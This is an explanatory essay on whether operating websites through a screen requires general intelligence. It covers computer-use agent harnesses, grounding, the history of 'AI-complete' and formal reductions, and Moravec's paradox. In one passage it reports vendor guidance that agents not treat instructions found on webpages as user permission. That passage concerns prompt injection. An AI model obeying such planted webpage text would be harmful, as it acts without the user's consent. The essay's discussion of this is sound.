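# Is Operating Websites Through a Screen an AI-Complete Problem?

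## How an AI agent operates a website, and what "AI-complete" means

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates software the way a person does, through the windows, buttons, menus and fields of a graphical user interface (GUI). The user writes a request in ordinary language, and the agent clicks, scrolls and types in websites or desktop programs until it judges the task done. Companies have offered such agents to the public since late 2024, mostly for tasks like filling in forms or comparing prices. The agents still fail at some of these tasks, and researchers disagree about why. Some blame weaknesses in a few separate skills, especially finding and clicking the right control, which developers could fix one at a time. Others think that reliably doing what a user wants on any website requires so much planning, common sense and self-checking that only a system with general intelligence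 could do it. Computer scientists call a problem AI-complete if solving it requires general intelligence.

One example of a task on a website is booking the cheapest refundable ticket for a train that arrives before 10 on Friday. Most people who have bought a ticket online could do this in a few minutes, and few would think of it as a test of intelligence.

### The loop

A language model takes in text and images and outputs text. To operate a browser, it needs a harness, the software that supplies its observations, carries out its actions, and sets its step limit and memory. OpenAI's *Computer use*, a developer guide written for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 (newer models have since come out), describes the basic cycle. The developer sends the model a task and a "computer" tool. The model replies with a call to that tool containing one or more actions. The harness runs the actions in order and sends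 back a new screenshot. This repeats until the model replies without a call, and any text in that reply is the final answer.

For the train ticket, the model's first reply is often just a request for a screenshot. The screenshot shows a booking page with an empty "From" field. The model identifies this as the field to fill and returns a click at some point (x, y), followed by an instruction to type the station's name. The next screenshot shows a list of suggestions under the field, two of them with nearly the same name. The model selects one, and the loop continues through the date, the search results, the fare conditions and the payment page.

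An agent needs only a few kinds of action to operate a website. OpenAI's tool has nine: click, double-click, scroll, type, wait, press a key, drag, move the pointer, and take a screenshot. *SCALECUA* (2026), a project that trains agents on synthetic tasks, uses a slightly longer list of equally familiar actions, with separate ones for pressing and releasing the mouse button. So the errand is difficult because the agent has to choose among these actions a few dozen times in a row, not because there are many of them.

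OpenAI's older preview tool allowed one action per call, while the current one lets the model send a batch. Batching saves time but can cause errors, because every action after the first is based on a screenshot that may be out of date. If the first click makes a cookie notice pop up, the text the agent types next may not reach the intended field.

The loop continues until the planning part of the agent decides that it has fulfilled the request, according to ICLR Blogposts' *Computer Use Survey*. *DSAgentBench* (2026), a test of data-science work on a real desktop, makes this explicit by giving the agent three special outputs, WAIT, FAIL and DONE. The model itself decides when to output DONE. Nothing in the basic loop compares the ticket with the request, so an agent that has bought a ticket for the wrong train, arriving at 10:40, stops in the same way as one that has bought the right ticket.

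Many harnesses add more components. ICLR Blogposts describe a typical design that passes control between a planner, a step planner, a module that interprets the screen and one that picks the action, sometimes with another that reflects on what went wrong. These modules are often the same language model given different prompts. A web-task result reported for "GPT-5.4" or "Claude" therefore measures the model in a particular harness, and the same model may score differently in another.

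### What the agent sees

A screenshot shows what a person would see, including the layout, colours, pictures, which button looks greyed out, and which window covers which. It leaves out whatever isn't on the screen, such as the trains further down the list, the options in a closed menu, or the address behind a link. It also provides no identifiers for the items on the page, so to press a button the model has to specify the button's location.

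In *SCALECUA* the model gives positions on a grid of 1000 by 1000, which the harness scales to a screen of 1280 by 800 pixels. A grid position (a, b) becomes the pixel (1.28a, 0.8b), so the model must output (750, 250) to click a button centred on pixel (960, 200). If it aims at Friday in a pop-up calendar but is off by 20 grid units horizontally, the pointer lands about 26 pixels away. In a calendar with cells 40 pixels wide, the agent would then pick Thursday or Saturday. OpenAI recommends sending screenshots at full resolution because this improves click accuracy, and warns developers who shrink the image that they must convert the model's coordinates back to the original size. Without that conversion, the harness will click in the wrong places even when the model has located its targets correctly.

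Instead of looking at a page, an agent can read a structured description of it. Browsers keep one for every page, the Document Object Model (DOM), which lists the page's elements and how they nest. The browser uses the DOM to build a second description, the accessibility tree, for screen readers and other assistive software. In *EntWorld* (2026), a benchmark of business software, the harness parses either the DOM or the accessibility tree into a list of visible elements, each with an identifier, a text description and the coordinates of its bounding box. *ProSoftArena* (2026), which covers professional desktop programs, supplies accessibility trees that give each control's name, its bounding box and whether the user can currently interact with it.

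With such a list, the model can write click(id) instead of click(x, y), which mostly removes the problem of aiming. The DOM can also contain things that no screenshot shows, like the full set of options in a closed menu. But it is long and cluttered, and it represents appearance poorly. A button covered by a pop-up is still in the DOM, and a seat map that the site draws as a picture may appear only as a single rectangle, with no individual seats listed.

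The accessibility tree is shorter and cleaner, but its quality depends on web developers labelling their controls, and many don't. ICLR Blogposts cite a finding that 95.9% of webpages contain accessibility errors, with around 57 per page, including missing image descriptions and form labels. A search button that is only a magnifying-glass icon may show up in the tree as a button with no name. This is one reason agent developers have moved towards screenshots. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark that spans several operating systems, uses only screenshots for its main experiments because every platform has them, whereas accessibility data can be incomplete or unavailable.

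Some systems mix these approaches. "Set-of-Marks" prompting overlays a number on each clickable element in the screenshot, so the model can look at the page and still answer with a number. *DSAgentBench* gives its agents both the screenshot and the tree in most of its experiments. OpenAI describes a harness in which the model writes short programs that inspect the DOM directly. For the train errand, such a program could collect every fare on the page and sort them by price, which is hardly operating a website "through a screen".

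Researchers use the term "grounding" for matching an intended target, such as "the Submit button", to the right place or element. In *HealthAdminBench* (2026), a set of healthcare administration tasks, agents that run in the benchmark's own harness express actions in terms like "click submit". Those with the accessibility tree attach the action to an element's identifier, while those with only a screenshot must also infer where on the screen the action belongs. (Two other agents, built on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, use their vendors' tools instead.) The tree makes grounding easier, but a results page may have fifteen buttons named "Select", and the agent must still work out which one goes with the 8:12 train.

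Researchers can vary what the agent observes while keeping the task fixed. *ComponentBench* (2026) runs the same tasks under four regimes: screenshot plus accessibility tree, screenshot with numbered marks, screenshot alone, and a separate framework called Browser-Use that adds DOM information and extra tools. The first three differ only in what the agent sees and how it refers to targets. Browser-Use also allows up to four actions per step, so an agent can take up to 80 actions within a 20-step budget, compared with 20 in the other regimes. An advantage for Browser-Use could therefore come from either the better information or the extra actions.

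### What the errand asks for

The most obvious requirement is pointing accurately. The agent has to click the date field, the right calendar cell, the small arrow that opens the fare details, and the correct "Select" button.

Once the results appear, the agent has to read them. The list may show departure times in large type and arrival times in small type, while the request concerns arrivals. "Refundable" may appear nowhere on the results page, only in the conditions of a fare called "Flex". The lowest price shown may be for a nonrefundable fare, and a booking fee on the last page may change which option is cheapest. The agent needs no special knowledge to understand these details, but it has to look for them and remember them across many screens.

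The agent also needs judgment to interpret the request. "Before 10" presumably means the morning, but "Friday" is less clear if the user asks on a Friday. The agent has to decide whether a ticket counts as refundable if the company keeps a fee or pays the money back as a voucher. If the cheapest train arrives at 5:20 and the next one costs slightly more and arrives at 9:30, following the request literally means booking the first, which would annoy many users. If the only refundable ticket left costs ten times the usual fare, the agent should probably stop and ask. ICLR Blogposts make the same point with an airline ticket, saying that an agent needs to know how to navigate the airline's site and also not to book a $10,000 flight.

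Developers can leave part of this judgment to the user. OpenAI advises that an agent do as much safe work as it can, then ask for confirmation immediately before any risky step, including every financial transaction. The agent should never guess personal data or treat instructions on a webpage as the user's permission. Under these rules, the agent would fill in everything up to the payment page, state the train, the price and the refund terms, and wait. This helps a good deal with the $10,000 ticket, but it helps less if the agent has misread the refund terms, because the user then approves terms the ticket doesn't have.

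The categories are also hard to tell apart in practice. An agent that clicks the "Select" button next to the wrong train may have aimed badly, read the wrong row, or forgotten that the ticket had to be refundable, and the click looks the same in all three cases.

### From toy pages to products

The idea of teaching a program to use a computer through its screen predates current models. In December 2016 OpenAI released Universe, a platform where agents received the pixels of games and browser tasks and responded with a virtual keyboard and mouse. *World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) applied the same idea to the web, using a collection of miniature pages that each posed one small task, such as choosing a date or pressing a named button. Agents of that period learned mostly by trial and error. According to ICLR Blogposts, researchers had to train their models from scratch, and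 the resulting language understanding was limited and brittle.

Large language models supplied that knowledge, and *Large Language Model-Brained GUI Agents* (2024) describes how models that could handle images as well as text began a new period in GUI automation. Two 2023 datasets shaped much of the later work. Mind2Web recorded how people carried out about two thousand tasks on real websites, while WebArena gave agents working replicas of a shop, a forum and other sites and checked the outcome. Anthropic released a "computer use" feature in October 2024, Google DeepMind announced Project Mariner that December, and OpenAI launched Operator in January 2025. OpenAI's developer tool first ran on a dedicated model, *computer-use-preview*, but the company has since moved it to GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model. This move is weak evidence that web use draws on general ability, because one model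 is also cheaper to maintain than two, and OpenAI gave GPT-5.4 new training for this kind of work.

### The word "AI-complete"

The term "AI-complete" is modeled on "NP-complete", a term from computational complexity theory. A problem belongs to the class NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, even if finding one seems to take impossibly long. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a computer can quickly translate every other problem in NP into it. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP.

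*Thinking About Foreign Policy* (Mallery, 1988) credits the computer scientist Fanya Montalvo with coining "AI-complete". Mallery, a political scientist at MIT, wanted computers to analyse political texts, and he explained in a footnote that understanding natural language was AI-complete, meaning as hard as the central problem of "making computers as intelligent as people". The paper dates from a 1988 conference, though MIT's copy is dated 1994. Erik Mueller had already used the term in his 1987 dissertation, *Daydreaming and Computation*. His definition was slightly different and closer to the mathematical original, in that a solution to any one problem of artificial intelligence would solve all the others.

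Mallery wrote in a second footnote that he expected a series of increasingly capable language systems between the programs of his day and a full solution. People would rewrite texts into a form that each system could process, and each new system would need less rewriting. Partial solutions to a problem can keep improving even if solving it fully is AI-complete. Web agents' steady progress and current failures therefore don't prove whether operating websites is a narrow task or an AI-complete one.

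In 1991 the word entered a well-known glossary of programmers' slang. The Jargon File's *AI-complete*, in its 2003 text, applies it to problems whose solution presupposes "a human-level intelligence", and adds that such a problem is "just too hard". The examples are seeing as well as a human and understanding language as well as a human. Both "may appear to be modular", the entry continues, but all attempts so far have foundered on the amount of context and intelligence they seem to need. The 1993 text of the Jargon File has the same sentence with the earlier year in it, and so does a copy on the site Cool Jargon of the Day, with 1996. The editors were reporting a run of failures and moving the date forward, which is quite different from proving that a modular solution can't exist. (Attempts at formal definitions came later.)

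Human-level general intelligence is also the right standard for websites. It means the ability to handle the broad range of intellectual tasks that a capable adult can handle, including unfamiliar ones, without new engineering for each. It doesn't require consciousness or genius in any field, and superhuman skill at one thing is not enough. This definition is somewhat vague, but it is clear enough to distinguish an agent that can only find buttons from one that could learn most office jobs.

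### Three questions in one

Whether operating websites is AI-complete depends on what "operating" covers, and people who argue about it often have different things in mind.

In the narrowest sense, operating a website means pointing at a target that someone names, such as "the Friday cell in the calendar." This seems to require far less than general intelligence. A person can point at a named button on a site whose purpose they don't understand, and a small model that has seen enough screenshots might do the same. But some cases are hard because the description identifies a control only to someone who knows what the program does.

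In its broadest sense, operating a website means achieving anything a person could achieve through a browser. This unrestricted task is AI-complete almost by definition. People use browsers to write software, run businesses, teach courses and negotiate contracts, so an agent that could do all of this as well as they do would have the general ability in question, regardless of how it clicked. This has little to do with websites, because the browser is only the channel for the work, and the same argument would apply to a telephone.

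The routine web task falls between the two. It is an ordinary, fully specified job on a website the agent has not encountered before. Most buyers of web agents want this, and most of the evidence concerns it, but neither of the easy answers applies to it. An agent might point perfectly and still book the non-refundable fare by mistake. On the other hand, clerical work has often turned out to need less general intelligence than it seemed to when only people did it, and booking pages are quite similar to one another.

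How hard a routine task is depends largely on whether it is really "fully specified". The train request doesn't cover what to do if the site offers a voucher instead of a refund, so someone would have to decide what the user meant. If such surprises are rare, or come in a few standard types, developers can train the agent for them or have it ask the user. If they keep appearing in new forms on new sites, the routine task has some of the difficulty of the unrestricted one.

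## Theoretical arguments about AI-completeness

A problem is AI-complete if solving it would provide the means to solve the other problems in AI. Computer scientists use reductions to prove similar claims about ordinary computation, and a few researchers have tried to apply them to AI. Their definitions lead quickly to a proof that the unrestricted web task (anything a person could achieve through a browser) is AI-complete. The proof doesn't cover narrower tasks such as buying a train ticket on an unfamiliar site, and the arguments that might cover them are much less formal.

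### How a reduction works

A reduction translates one problem into another. Suppose a bookkeeper receives a $20 payment and wants to know whether it exactly covers some of a customer's unpaid invoices, which are for $4, $7, $9 and $14. She can turn this into a knapsack problem. In the knapsack problem, you have a list of items with weights and values, and must decide whether some selection weighs at most W and is worth at least V. The bookkeeper treats each invoice as an item whose weight and value both equal its amount, and sets both W and V to 20. Any selection that weighs at most 20 and is worth at least 20 must add up to exactly 20. A program for knapsack problems would pick the items 4, 7 and 9, which are the invoices the payment covers.

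This translation takes almost no work. If it had involved trying every combination of invoices, the knapsack program would have been unnecessary. Complexity theorists therefore require a translation to run in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. Under that condition, a fast method for the knapsack problem gives a fast method for the invoice problem, so the knapsack problem is at least as hard. Every problem in NP translates into the invoice problem, and therefore into the knapsack problem, so the knapsack problem is NP-complete. In 1972 Richard Karp used chains of such translations to show that 21 problems are NP-complete.

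Completeness describes a problem's hardest cases, and many cases are easy. A bookkeeper looking for invoices that add up to a $20 payment can go through hundreds of them one at a time, keeping a list of the totals up to $20 that she can reach. After the $4 and $7 invoices the list is 0, 4, 7 and 11, and after the $9 invoice it includes 20. The work stays small if the payment is small. So restricting a complete problem can remove the difficulty, but it doesn't always. Deciding whether a map can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbours match is NP-complete, even though maps are a very restricted kind of network.

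### Formal definitions of AI-completeness

A theory of AI problems faces an obstacle that the theory of NP doesn't, because nobody has formally stated what it takes to understand a sentence. *Towards a theory of AI completeness* (Shahaf and Amir, 2007) avoids this obstacle by including a person in the model of computation. Its "human-assisted" Turing machine is a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, that can also ask a person a question and continue with the answer. According to a project description from the University of Illinois, Amir was motivated by AI researchers' practice of splitting hard problems into elements and solving those in isolation, which he thought missed the underlying computational issue.

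In this model, a problem's complexity is a pair, ⟨human work, machine work⟩. *AI-Completeness* (Šekrst, 2020) gives several examples. Text recognition probably has complexity ⟨O(1), poly(n)⟩ for a text of length n, meaning that human work stays fixed as the text gets longer, while machine work grows polynomially. A Turing test, where a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, has complexity ⟨O(n), O(n)⟩ for n sentences if the person remembers what came before, so both grow linearly. If the machine has to resend the whole conversation each time, it sends 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 sentences, and machine work rises to O(n²). If the person also needs time to reread it all, human work rises to O(n²) too.

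The theory offers a convenient way to describe a web agent that asks for help. An agent might click through forty screens on its own and ask the user only whether a voucher counts as a refund, so the human's share is one question. But the count doesn't reflect how hard the question is. The agent could instead collect all the trains and fare conditions and ask the user which ticket to buy, which is also one question but leaves the user most of the thinking. The theory also assumes the human's abilities without explaining them, so it can't show whether a machine without general intelligence could answer in the human's place.

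Yampolskiy's 2012 conference paper, *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*, stays closer to the definition of NP-completeness. He imagines a "Human Oracle", a function that takes a string of text and returns a human answer. A stronger version, which he calls HumanBest, can do anything that any human mind can do. A problem is AI-complete if the Human Oracle can solve it and every other problem the Oracle can solve reduces to it in polynomial time. A problem is AI-hard if some AI-complete problem reduces to it, whether or not people can solve it. It is AI-easy if an ordinary computer could solve it quickly with the help of an oracle for some AI problem.

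Yampolskiy's first AI-complete problem is the Turing test. Every problem the Human Oracle can solve has an input string and an output string, so an examiner can pose the input as a question and expect the output as the answer. He then reduces the Turing test to question answering, provided questions can refer to earlier ones, and reduces question answering to speech understanding by using text-to-speech software to convert the questions into speech. Chess isn't AI-complete, because a starting position can encode only a limited amount of information. Programming is AI-hard but not known to be AI-complete, because it includes tasks that people may be unable to do, such as writing a program that passes the Turing test.

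The proof has a gap. When an examiner asks for a theorem in topology, most people will say "no idea", and a machine can pass for a person by giving the same reply without solving anything. The reduction works only if the examiner insists on the best answer any human could give, a standard no single person meets. For websites, it makes more sense to use a capable adult as the oracle. Šekrst adds that AI-completeness still lacks a full mathematical formalisation, and that a system can be useful without solving a hard problem exactly, as people are when they find good but imperfect routes for a travelling salesman. Still, Yampolskiy's treatment of chess provides a practical test, which is whether an arbitrary question can be posed within the problem.

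### The argument from what a browser can contain

Anyone can take a question from a Turing test, put it in a chat window on a webpage, and give an agent the task of replying. Pasting the question into a page does nothing to answer it, and a person could do the resulting task. An agent that could do every unrestricted web task could therefore pass the Turing test, including the version with the demanding examiner if the oracle is HumanBest. This makes the unrestricted web task AI-complete by Yampolskiy's definition.

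Operating websites may require general intelligence even if conversation does not, because a browser can also be used to take university exams and do entire jobs. The agent would have to pass exams in law and physics. It would also have to be able to handle insurance claims for a year, learn the firm's habits, calm angry customers, and notice errors in a colleague's figures.

Even the train errand can grow into something like this. Suppose every suitable train is full and the user writes, "Get me there by 10 on Friday, whatever it takes." The agent might argue with the rail company's support staff, find a colleague who is driving the same way, or persuade the other people at the meeting to start at noon. It can do all of this in a browser, and there is no obvious limit to what it might need to know.

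The argument is sound, but the browser is only the channel for this work. A short script can click in a chat window's text box, type a given reply and click "Send". Conversely, an agent could know everything needed for the law exam and still fail because it can't get the exam site's calendar to accept a date, and the argument doesn't establish whether that defect would be minor or fundamental.

Yampolskiy's definitions also limit how hard the problem can be. A simple program with access to a question-answering oracle could buy a ticket by describing each screen to the oracle, asking what a sensible person would do next, and carrying out the answer. Buying a ticket is therefore AI-easy, which means that human-level question answering would be enough to do it, as long as the descriptions left out nothing important. The task could still be hard in the everyday sense. A web agent's harness is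 roughly such a program, with a language model in place of the oracle.

Extending the completeness proof to routine tasks would require encoding an arbitrary question in an ordinary ticket purchase. Suppose a rail site serves 2,000 stations, sells tickets 90 days ahead, and offers a choice of 24 arrival hours and three types of fare. That gives 2,000 × 2,000 × 90 × 24 × 3 possible requests, or about 26 billion, which is fewer than the number of possible eight-letter strings. Like the chessboard, the booking form has too few possible inputs to encode an arbitrary question, such as one about Hamlet's motives.

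A defender of the proof could put the question on the web page instead. A rail company's fare conditions might say that a ticket is refundable only if a certain mathematical conjecture is true, and the agent would then have to settle the conjecture to buy the right ticket. So if all possible websites count, even a fully specified purchase can be as hard as any problem. Real rail companies don't write such conditions, because they want customers to be able to buy tickets quickly. The difficulty of the routine task therefore depends on what ordinary sites contain, which can't be determined from a definition. The proof's failure doesn't show that the task is easy, either, because some restricted problems, like the one about maps, are as hard as the originals.

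The difficulty of machine translation similarly depends on the text and the quality required. The essay *What if we had oracles for common machine learning problems?* notes that people sometimes call translation AI-complete, even though translation services do a serviceable job on many texts without being anywhere near general intelligence. A superb translation of a novel may require the translator to follow allusions and wordplay over long stretches of text and understand a good deal about the reader's state of mind, while a usable translation of a hotel's cancellation policy requires neither.

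### Su's case that websites are hard in themselves

In *Computer Use: Modern Moravec's Paradox* (2025), Yu Su, a computer scientist at Ohio State University who co-created the Mind2Web dataset, makes an argument that does concern websites. He doesn't use the term AI-complete, but he thinks reliable computer use depends on abilities that separated the models of 2025 from general intelligence. He considers clicking and typing only the superficial part of the task. Every interface, he writes, is "a lossy rendering of a hidden program", which has its own concepts, business rules, and conditions on what the user can do when. The agent has to infer this program from the rendering.

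A booking page might show a price and a "Select" button without showing that the site holds the fare for only ten minutes, or that pressing Back resets the date to today. An agent that reacts only to what it sees might go back to compare fares and then buy a ticket for the wrong day, while one that has guessed that the date resets would check it again. Access to the page's underlying text, the DOM, doesn't solve this problem, because many of the site's rules run on the company's server and never reach the browser.

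People face the same loss of information, though, and most of them manage to buy a ticket on a site they have never seen. Designers put the date picker where travellers expect it and copy the order of steps from other sites, because a company loses customers when its site's hidden program is hard to guess. The agent still has to infer things, but on a consumer site designers have usually tried to make the inference easy. Internal business software gets less of this design work, because employees can't switch to another product.

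Su also argues that every site has its own vocabulary and rules. An issue in GitHub is a ticket in Jira, a card in Trello and a task in Asana. Some shops require a login before asking for an address, while others take payment first and create the account afterwards. Some forms check the postal code early, and others only on submission. Su concludes that a monolithic model probably can't capture this endless, changing variety, and he expects reliable agents to be modular systems with parts that adapt.

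That conclusion is stronger than his examples support. A model that can read a site while using it doesn't need to know all this variety in advance, and people don't know it in advance either. The examples do show that an agent has to adapt while it works, but they don't show how much. Recognising that a Trello card is much like a Jira ticket takes little adaptation for a language model, while working out an unwritten rule that exists at a single company takes much more.

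Su's argument about tacit knowledge concerns unwritten rules. Employees know the usual steps for filing an expense claim and which purchases need whose approval, often from experience alone. His extreme example is the console for Amazon's cloud services, where hundreds of tools combine into thousands of workflows and professionals typically train for months to earn a certificate. Su doubts that a general-purpose agent could learn such things without a long period on the job. He makes a similar point about preferences. Grocery shoppers know which brands they like and when a generic will do, but explaining this to an agent would take longer than doing the shopping themselves.

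This part of the case is persuasive for office work but weaker for the train ticket, because most of what a traveller needs to know about fares is written down. It also confuses missing information with missing ability. Not knowing the approval rules doesn't make a new employee unintelligent, and she can learn them by asking a colleague or from the first form that is rejected. An agent that has never been given the rules also needs someone to supply them, but if it still makes the same mistake after the tenth rejection, it lacks an ability that general intelligence includes.

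Su supported his case with the scores of the time. Agents scored around 30–60% on academic benchmarks such as OSWorld, WebArena and Online-Mind2Web, which consisted mostly of simple tasks, while many uses would need 95% or more. Newer agents have since scored above the 30–60% range on the older tests, so these figures are outdated, as is his conclusion from them that agents were still far from practical use. His premises are about websites and workplaces rather than models, and they remain true, but they now give weaker support for the claim that the problem will stay difficult for AI. Scores rose even though websites didn't become more consistent, so idiosyncratic interfaces can't have been as large an obstacle as the low scores made them seem, at least on the kinds of sites that benchmarks use.

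### Moravec's paradox

The paradox in Su's title comes from the robotics researcher Hans Moravec. In *Mind Children* (1988), he observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but that giving them a one-year-old's perception and mobility was difficult or impossible. Su's main historical example is the Summer Vision Project of 1966, in which MIT students were supposed to spend one summer writing a program that described the objects in an image. Su says image captioning became good enough about five decades later. He saw the paradox return in 2025, when AI models reached gold-medal level on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems but remained unreliable at ordinary computer chores.

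Moravec explained the pattern by evolution. Seeing and moving feel effortless because brains have been evolving to do them for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract thought is so recent that people are still bad at it. The newsletter Gradient Updates uses this explanation to forecast which jobs AI will automate first, but concedes that the evidence is limited.

The explanation fits websites badly. People did not evolve to use websites, and they learn to use them much as they learn algebra. By Moravec's reasoning, a skill that new should be easy for machines. Su could reply that using a website relies on older abilities, such as perception and keeping track of a goal. That may be true, but algebra probably relies on older abilities too.

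The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan raises a similar objection to Moravec's original argument in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026). He suspects that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a person or machine could learn without the older abilities underneath it. He also points out that nobody has tested the paradox, which would require comparing how hard a broad sample of tasks is for people and for AI. Researchers tend to ignore tasks that are easy for both, like tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, like predicting stock prices. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, so the paradox seems to be confirmed.

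Narayanan thinks it matters more whether a domain is closed or open. Chess is closed, because its rules are fully specified and a program can play millions of games and learn the result of each one immediately. Law is open, and nobody can quickly find out which of a million legal arguments are good. A booking site falls in between. Its rules are fixed, as in chess, but the agent has to discover them while using the site. Developers can build a copy of the site and check automatically whether the agent bought the right ticket, which gives them feedback for training with little effort. It is harder to check automatically whether the user would have wanted the agent to stop and ask about the voucher.

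### What happened to earlier "AI-complete" problems

Calling website operation AI-complete would be informative if problems given that label had usually turned out to need general intelligence. The CAPTCHA, the test that asks web users to prove they are human, is a useful case because its inventors stated precisely what a solution would show. In *CAPTCHA* (2003), von Ahn, Blum and colleagues wanted tests that most people could pass and current programs couldn't, such as reading a distorted word. They argued by reduction that any program that did well on such a test would also solve an open problem in AI. The test would therefore keep working until someone broke it, and breaking it would be a useful advance.

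One of their tests shows a picture next to a distorted picture, and the viewer must decide whether the second is a version of the first. A researcher can use a program that is good at this test to find the original of a distorted picture. The researcher runs the program on the distorted picture paired with each picture in the collection, then chooses at random among the pictures it accepts. If the program passes the test with probability η and the collection has N pictures, this method finds the right original with probability at least η / (1 + 2N(1 − η)). With 1,000 pictures and a pass rate of 99.9%, this lower bound is about 33%. With a pass rate of 99%, it falls below 5%, because small errors accumulate over a thousand comparisons. A valid reduction can therefore be of little use unless the solver is nearly perfect.

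Von Ahn and colleagues never claimed that their tests were AI-complete. They called a problem "hard" if no current program solved it and the AI community agreed that finding one was difficult, so hardness was a matter of expert opinion at a given time. They also noted that many AI researchers expected all such problems to fall eventually. One was already falling. Their paper reports that a program by Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik could pass Yahoo's test about 80% of the time. *Video CAPTCHAs*, a later proposal for a replacement, cites break rates as high as 60% for the test on Microsoft's Hotmail. Šekrst describes a 2018 system that solved the text CAPTCHAs of several sites with 100% accuracy, taking a twentieth of a second each on an ordinary PC. It used a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks trained against each other, to produce imitation CAPTCHAs for training. That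 system was entirely narrow. It could read distorted letters, and it couldn't have held a conversation or bought a ticket. (Other kinds of CAPTCHA still block web agents today.)

Vision had a stronger claim to the label. Yampolskiy quotes an argument from a 1992 encyclopedia of AI that interpreting images may need general intelligence if one takes "interpreting" broadly enough. Researchers made progress first on the narrower problem of recognising objects. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet competition, where programs had to name the object in a photograph. *The Way Forward with AI-Complete Problems* (Groppe and Jain, 2024) reports that the correct name was missing from AlexNet's five best guesses 15.3% of the time, compared with about 26% for the runner-up. AlexNet could only sort pictures into categories. Narayanan notes that researchers had worked out most of the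 ideas behind deep learning in the 1980s, but the breakthrough required graphics processors. The lack of suitable hardware therefore made object recognition look more mysterious than it was for decades. Models trained on both images and text later came to do well at the broader problem of explaining what is happening in an arbitrary picture.

Work on language went differently. According to the same encyclopedia, understanding language takes encyclopedic knowledge, so a complete language system would also be a complete intelligent system. Narrow programs solved parts of the problem, such as sorting reviews by sentiment, but the systems that could discuss almost any subject were large language models, which could also translate, summarise and write code. This is roughly what the theory of AI-completeness would predict. Groppe and Jain, who define AI-complete problems as those that need general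 intelligence for human-level performance, describe GPT-3, a language model from 2020, as far from general intelligence but too advanced to count as narrow.

Researchers sometimes disagree about whether a problem has been solved. In a Bongard problem, the solver sees two sets of diagrams and must find a feature that every diagram in one set has and every diagram in the other lacks. Von Ahn and colleagues wrote in 2003 that programs already solved these problems more reliably than people, but Šekrst still listed them as AI-hard in 2020. They could both be right if the programs handled a known collection of puzzles and the label refers to any puzzle someone might invent. But if people apply the label only to unsolved problems, a program's success can never be evidence against it.

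This history gives some reason to expect that routine web tasks will be solved before unrestricted ones, as object recognition and serviceable translation were. It gives less guidance about what kind of system will be needed. A general-purpose model's success at a task doesn't prove that the task requires generality. Such a model can read distorted words, for example, but a small specialised network did that years earlier. Success by a narrow system is much more informative, because if a model trained only to operate interfaces, and no good at anything else, could reliably buy the right ticket on sites it had never seen, the routine web task would not be AI-complete.

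## What the narrow and the general explanation predict

Researchers can also learn from agents' failures if they work out beforehand what each explanation of those failures predicts. The narrow explanation is that agents lack a few separable skills, such as working a date picker. The general explanation is that they lack abilities that most intellectual work requires, such as planning, inferring hidden facts and checking results.

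Either the narrow or the general explanation could account for an agent buying a ticket for the wrong train. They predict different results when someone changes one factor and keeps the rest fixed.

### Five predictions

| Change | Narrow explanation | General explanation | Section with the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding becomes perfect | Most failures disappear | Most failures remain, because the agent now clicks precisely on the wrong things | Tests of finding and clicking the right place; Experiments that change the interface and keep the task |
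| Code or an API replaces the screen | Success rises close to 100% | Success rises a little, and mistakes about the request and the site's rules remain | Experiments that change the interface and keep the task |
| Tasks grow longer | Success falls at the rate that a small, constant chance of slipping implies | Success falls faster, because plans go stale and unnoticed errors spread | Benchmarks of whole tasks, from minutes to hours |
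| Developers train a small specialist model | It matches much larger models on whole tasks, even on new sites | It matches them at clicking and falls behind on whole tasks | Comparisons across models and people |
| General ability rises without interface training | Web scores barely move | Web scores rise too | Comparisons across models and people |

Both explanations could be partly right, so the size of an effect matters as well as its direction. A modest gain from perfect grounding doesn't prove that misclicks were rare, because some runs with a misclick would have failed anyway. Suppose 40% of runs contain a fatal misclick and, independently, 40% contain a fatal misreading of the request. Then 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of runs succeed. Perfect grounding would raise this to 60%, a gain of 24 points rather than 40, because 16% of runs contain both errors.

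Replacing the screen with code also changes the feedback an agent gets, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares agents that work through screenshots with agents that type commands. A command returns an exit code that shows whether it worked, whereas a screenshot contains more information but leaves the agent to work out whether its click did anything. An agent that does better with code may therefore have been bad at aiming its clicks or bad at noticing when they failed. If it does no better, the result is much more informative and counts against the narrow explanation.

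The last two changes rarely happen separately. Companies tend to improve a model's general ability and its interface training in the same release, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.4. Small specialist models often start from a language model that already contains much general knowledge, for example about trains and refunds.

A defender of either explanation can also explain away a failed prediction. If perfect grounding doesn't help much, a defender of the narrow one can say that the missing skill was reading tables, and later that it was remembering what the tables said. This is legitimate as long as each new skill can be trained separately. But if the added skills come to include planning and checking one's own work, the narrow explanation has become the general one.

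### Double dissociation

The last two rows of the table suggest looking for two models with opposite profiles, one that is good at interfaces but weak at everything else, and one that is strong at law or mathematics but very bad at using a booking page. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation, a term Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced in 1955 for pairs of brain-injured patients.

In *Double Dissociation*, Davies describes two famous patients with contrasting memory impairments. After surgery on his temporal lobes, HM could still repeat a string of digits but couldn't commit new events to long-term memory. KF, after a head injury, could recall only the first of two digits, yet he learned new material normally. Psychologists had believed that memories pass through the short-term store to reach the long-term one. Because KF's case didn't fit that theory, though HM's did, it lost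 ground to theories with a separate route into long-term memory.

One patient who can do one task but not another is not enough to show that the tasks rely on separate systems, because one task may be harder. Someone who can read common words but not rare ones, for example, doesn't have separate systems for the two. In the same way, an agent may click well and plan badly only because planning is harder.

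Even a comparison of two models can be misleading. Suppose model A scores 80% at clicking and 40% at mathematics, while model B scores 30% and 35%. A is better at clicking than at mathematics and B is the reverse, but A beats B at both, so B may just have less of a single ability on which clicking depends more heavily. Davies, following the psychologist Tim Shallice, explains that to rule this out, A must beat B at one task and B must beat A at the other, by significant margins. Differing amounts of one ability can't produce that pattern, as long as having more of the ability never lowers a score.

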